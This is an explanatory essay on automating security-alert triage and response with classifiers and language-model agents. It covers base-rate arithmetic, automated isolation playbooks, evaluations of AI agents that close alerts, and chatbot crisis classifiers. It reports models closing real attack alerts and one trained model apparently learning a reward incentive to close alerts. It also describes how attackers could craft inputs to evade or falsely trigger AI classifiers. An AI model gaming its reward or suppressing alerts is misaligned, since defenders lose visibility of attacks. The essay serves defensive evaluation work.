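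The word "playbook" has two meanings here. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, uses it to mean a list of steps for people to follow. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes software that carries out the steps itself, for example by quarantining a machine, blocking traffic or revoking a login.

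Official cybersecurity guidance leaves more room for judgement than an ambulance service's response table. The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote its *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) for federal bodies to use on confirmed malicious activity, not raw alerts. Staff first have to rule out authorised activity, such as an administrator using remote tools to install updates. Nelson and colleagues also want someone to verify each report before sorting it by type and priority. They say organisations *should* let staff choose containment steps by hand, but should only *consider* automatic containment. An organisation that connects an AI's category directly to an automated playbook removes the confirmation step that both documents rely on.

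### One million alerts

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied 115 million alerts that one security operations centre received over four years. About 0.01% related to true attacks, or 100 in every million. Suppose a classifier recognises 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and a playbook isolates a machine for every flagged alert:

| | Real attack | Not an attack | Total |
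|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine isolated** | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| **Alert closed** | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the isolations are warranted. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, so at these rates the playbook would trigger about 240 to 1,350 isolations a day, though several might be of the same machine.

A response can be right even when few of the alarms that trigger it are correct, as the Danish trauma teams showed. There are 101 needless isolations for each warranted one, so isolating every flagged machine is worthwhile on average if a missed attack is more than 101 times as bad as a needless isolation. That could be true for an office laptop, which its owner can do without for an hour, but it is much less likely for the server that holds a hospital's patient records. The response table should therefore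 account for the machine as well as the type of attack.

The result also depends on what counts as an attack. Yang and colleagues classed 27% of the alerts as attack attempts that failed, and 49% as benign triggers, where the rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate business reason. If failed attempts count as attacks, the same classifier's alarms are right 97% of the time instead of under 1%. But isolating a machine that nobody broke into achieves little, so the figure of under 1% is the right one for this playbook. A playbook that blocks the sender's address could use the 97% figure. Such differences probably explain some of the spread in published false-positive rates. *CORTEX* (2025) cites estimates ranging from 40–45% of alerts to nearly 99%.

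An alert also differs from a patient because one attack can set off many alerts, so analysts who miss one alert can still catch the attack. The centre had 11 successful attacks in the four years, or roughly 1,000 alerts per attack. Related alerts can also sensibly be combined before anyone responds. In risk-based alerting, software adds up scores from related alerts and notifies an analyst only when the risk is high. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) reports that one centre's true positive rate rose from 7% to 33% after adopting it, and that another's false positive rate fell from 78% to 48%. These are presumably shares of alerts, and centres with disappointing results may be less likely to publish them.

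### Language models that close alerts

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, 225 of which were caused by the attack. The model could search the surrounding logs before it closed an alert or passed it to an analyst. Across five ways of organising this work, it wrongly closed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

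The model often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. In a design where it chose each search based on the previous result, it closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Having the model review its own decisions did not help. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

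Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that can close an alert only after it has found evidence of a harmless explanation or has searched thoroughly enough. A second agent challenges the proposed decision, and a third makes the final one. This system missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other designs.

On a subset of 300 alerts, the agent that gathered the evidence caught 92.6% of the attack alerts by itself, the same share as the full system. The agents that handled the challenge and the final decision therefore do not seem to have reduced the misses, but they cut the false alarms from five to one. The first agent alone used less than a fifth of the computing and might be good enough for most services.

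The test was also easier than it looks. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have beaten all six systems with no false alarms. On a real network, harmless activity also sets off such rules, so this shortcut would fail, and the 3.1% might not apply there either. In a second scenario, the system caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms.

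Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, tested an Amazon Web Services agent on 794 simulated cases based on past incidents. It found a larger share of the attacks than the 85–90% they give for experienced analysts, and rejected about the same share of harmless cases. Both tests contained far more attacks than a real stream of alerts does. The last row below keeps each system's error rates but assumes that only 0.01% of alerts are attacks:

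| | Tsegai and colleagues, new system | Begimher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, share of test cases | 18.0% | 59.8% |
| Attacks missed | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Harmless cases flagged | 1.2% | 26.6% |
| Flagged cases that were attacks | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| The same share at a 0.01% base rate | 0.8% | 0.04% |

If other software filters the alerts first, the agent would do better than the last row suggests. A centre should therefore measure the base rate among the alerts that will reach the agent.

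Small tests cannot show whether a system is fit to isolate machines automatically. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 135 alert scenarios, a mix of real attacks and false alarms. Even if all 135 had been harmless and a model had flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.2%. At the real base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01% for half of all isolations to be warranted. Demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 harmless alerts without one false alarm. A large centre receives that many in about a day, and it could run the classifier on them with the playbook switched off and have analysts check the alerts it flags.

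### A fixed limit on what the model may close

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated the network of a very large technology company. Detection software found 39 attacks and passed its alerts to a language model, which could close them. The model closed about 90% of the false alarms. But Gemini 4 also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks, and a smaller model did so for 17, so analysts would never have seen those attacks.

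Canale then limited the model's authority. Any alert with a risk score of at least 0.9 bypassed the model and went to an analyst, and the model could close other alerts only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. The detection software in this version was also better. It found 127 attacks in three simulated networks, and only 25 of them depended on the model's decision. Gemini 4 missed none of the 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

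Zero misses in 25 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 11.3%, by the same calculation as for medical emergencies. On three new simulated networks, the model missed 4 of the 23 attacks whose detection depended on it. According to Canale's own breakdown, most of the improvement came from the cleaner alerts the model received. The confidence rule kept four attacks from being missed but added 2.5 false alarms a day.

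### When the false alarm does the damage

Begimher and colleagues score their agent with a formula that gives detection nine times the weight of rejecting false alarms, partly because, they say, a false alarm wastes an analyst's time but does no direct harm to security. That reasoning holds for an agent that advises analysts, but not for one whose classification starts a playbook. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured automated-response platform may classify ordinary behaviour as an incident, isolate the system and disrupt services. It considers automated-response platforms unsuitable for most organisations without an experienced security team.

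Sending an unnecessary ambulance harms other patients only when ambulances are scarce, but isolating a computer system unnecessarily can stop payroll or a hospital laboratory at any time. The assumption that misses are worse than false alarms therefore needs checking for each response. CISA tells agencies to weigh containment against its effect on their mission and the availability of services.

Training can also set the ratio without anyone choosing it. Canale trained a small model with a reward of 1 point for closing a false alarm, half a point for sending an attack to an analyst, nothing for sending a false alarm to one, and minus 1 for closing an attack. Under this scheme, closing an alert earns more reward on average whenever the chance of an attack is below 40%. By the threshold rule, this treats a missed attack as only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The model closed 36% of alerts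 for unfamiliar types of attack before training and between 43% and 86% after it, across six runs. Canale suspects that the model had learned the incentive but could not confirm this. Making the penalty for closing attacks five times as large gave mixed results.

Some security responses are easier to undo than medical ones, because staff can reconnect a machine or unlock an account in moments. The lost hours of work can't be recovered, however, and wiping and rebuilding a machine can't be reversed. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long a containment measure should last, with some emergency measures removed within hours. A playbook could apply this by isolating a machine for one hour and then reconnecting it unless an analyst extends the isolation. If a machine is very likely under attack, it would be safer to keep it isolated by default until someone has checked it.

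Even a correctly classified security alert can call for a slower response. CISA advises defenders to learn as much as they can about an intruder before they act, because a partial response can reveal that they have noticed. Unlike an ambulance crew, defenders have to weigh that risk against the risk of leaving the intruder inside while they investigate.

### Crisis messages and blocked answers

AI chatbots can use the same arrangement for users in distress. A classifier checks for signs of suicidal thoughts, and a positive result brings up a fixed message with a helpline number, such as ChatGPT Health's crisis banner. Another classifier might check for misuse and block the answer.

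In an invented example, 1,000 of a million conversations involve someone at risk of suicide, and the classifier recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 900 conversations involving someone at risk and 9,990 others, or about 11 wrong flags for each right one. That is easy to accept if the response is a banner with a helpline number, because failing to show the number to someone in danger is surely more than 11 times as bad as showing it to someone who is not.

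If the flag instead sent the police to the user's home, they would visit 11 wrongly flagged users for each correctly flagged one. Some of those visits could do serious harm, and people who heard of them might stop telling the chatbot how they feel, which would make later cases harder to recognise. The provider could show the banner at a low threshold and have a trained person review the conversation before any referral.

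Blocking an answer falls somewhere between these. A nurse who needs to know a drug's lethal dose to keep a patient safe loses a useful answer but can look it up elsewhere. If the flag also closes the nurse's account, the same classification error does far more harm.

The provider seldom learns whether a flag was right, because the record does not show whether the user was in danger, phoned the helpline or was writing a story. The reference standard therefore usually has to be the opinion of reviewers who read the conversation. These reviewers may agree with each other and still miss people who describe their despair in mild words.

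### Misses that random checks won't find

Security centres share this problem, because a closed alert may get no further review. An ambulance service can audit a random sample of its low-priority calls, but a similar audit of closed security alerts would probably miss the errors because they are so rare. Suppose the classifier recognises 60% of the 100 attack alerts in a million, about what the best of the five designs managed. The other 40 would be among roughly 990,000 closed alerts, and an audit of 1,000 closed alerts would have about a 4% chance of including one of them.

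Each check can also be slow. Yang and colleagues found that the centre detected most true attacks within a day but took 53 days on average to investigate them. A hospital, by contrast, can often learn from a single blood test whether a patient had a heart attack.

Unlike a hospital, a security team can create real cases with known answers. Begimher and colleagues took 129 patterns from past incidents and replayed variations of them in controlled cloud systems. A centre could stage such attacks regularly and count how many of the resulting alerts its AI closes. This count would cover only the kinds of attack that somebody thought to stage. In Canale's simulation, hand-tuned detection rules caught 85% of attacks of the types that existed when the rules were tuned, and 22% of attacks of types added later.

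### Someone who wants the wrong category

An attacker wants the security alert closed, and a person who means to misuse a chatbot wants the request to look innocent. In medical dispatch, some callers may exaggerate to get help sooner, but hardly anyone with an emergency tries to seem well.

Every error rate measured on past cases is less reliable in security, because an attacker can choose what the next case looks like. The limits on harmful errors described earlier assume that the next case comes from the same population as the previous ones. Suppose again that a system misses 3% of most cases and 23% of a small group, for an average of 5%. In medicine, the average stays near 5% as long as the mix of patients stays the same. In security, attackers who discover the weak group can design attacks that fall into it, and the average rises towards 23%. The miss rate in the worst group is therefore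 a better guide than the average. If many organisations use the same model, a weakness found at one is likely to exist at the others.

An adversary may also want a false alarm. If a playbook automatically shuts down a vital service whenever the classifier flags an attack, anyone who can trigger that flag can shut down the service. Testing on ordinary alerts would not reveal this risk, even if the measured false-alarm rate was very low. This is a strong reason to require human approval before isolating systems that people depend on, even when the classifier has an excellent record.
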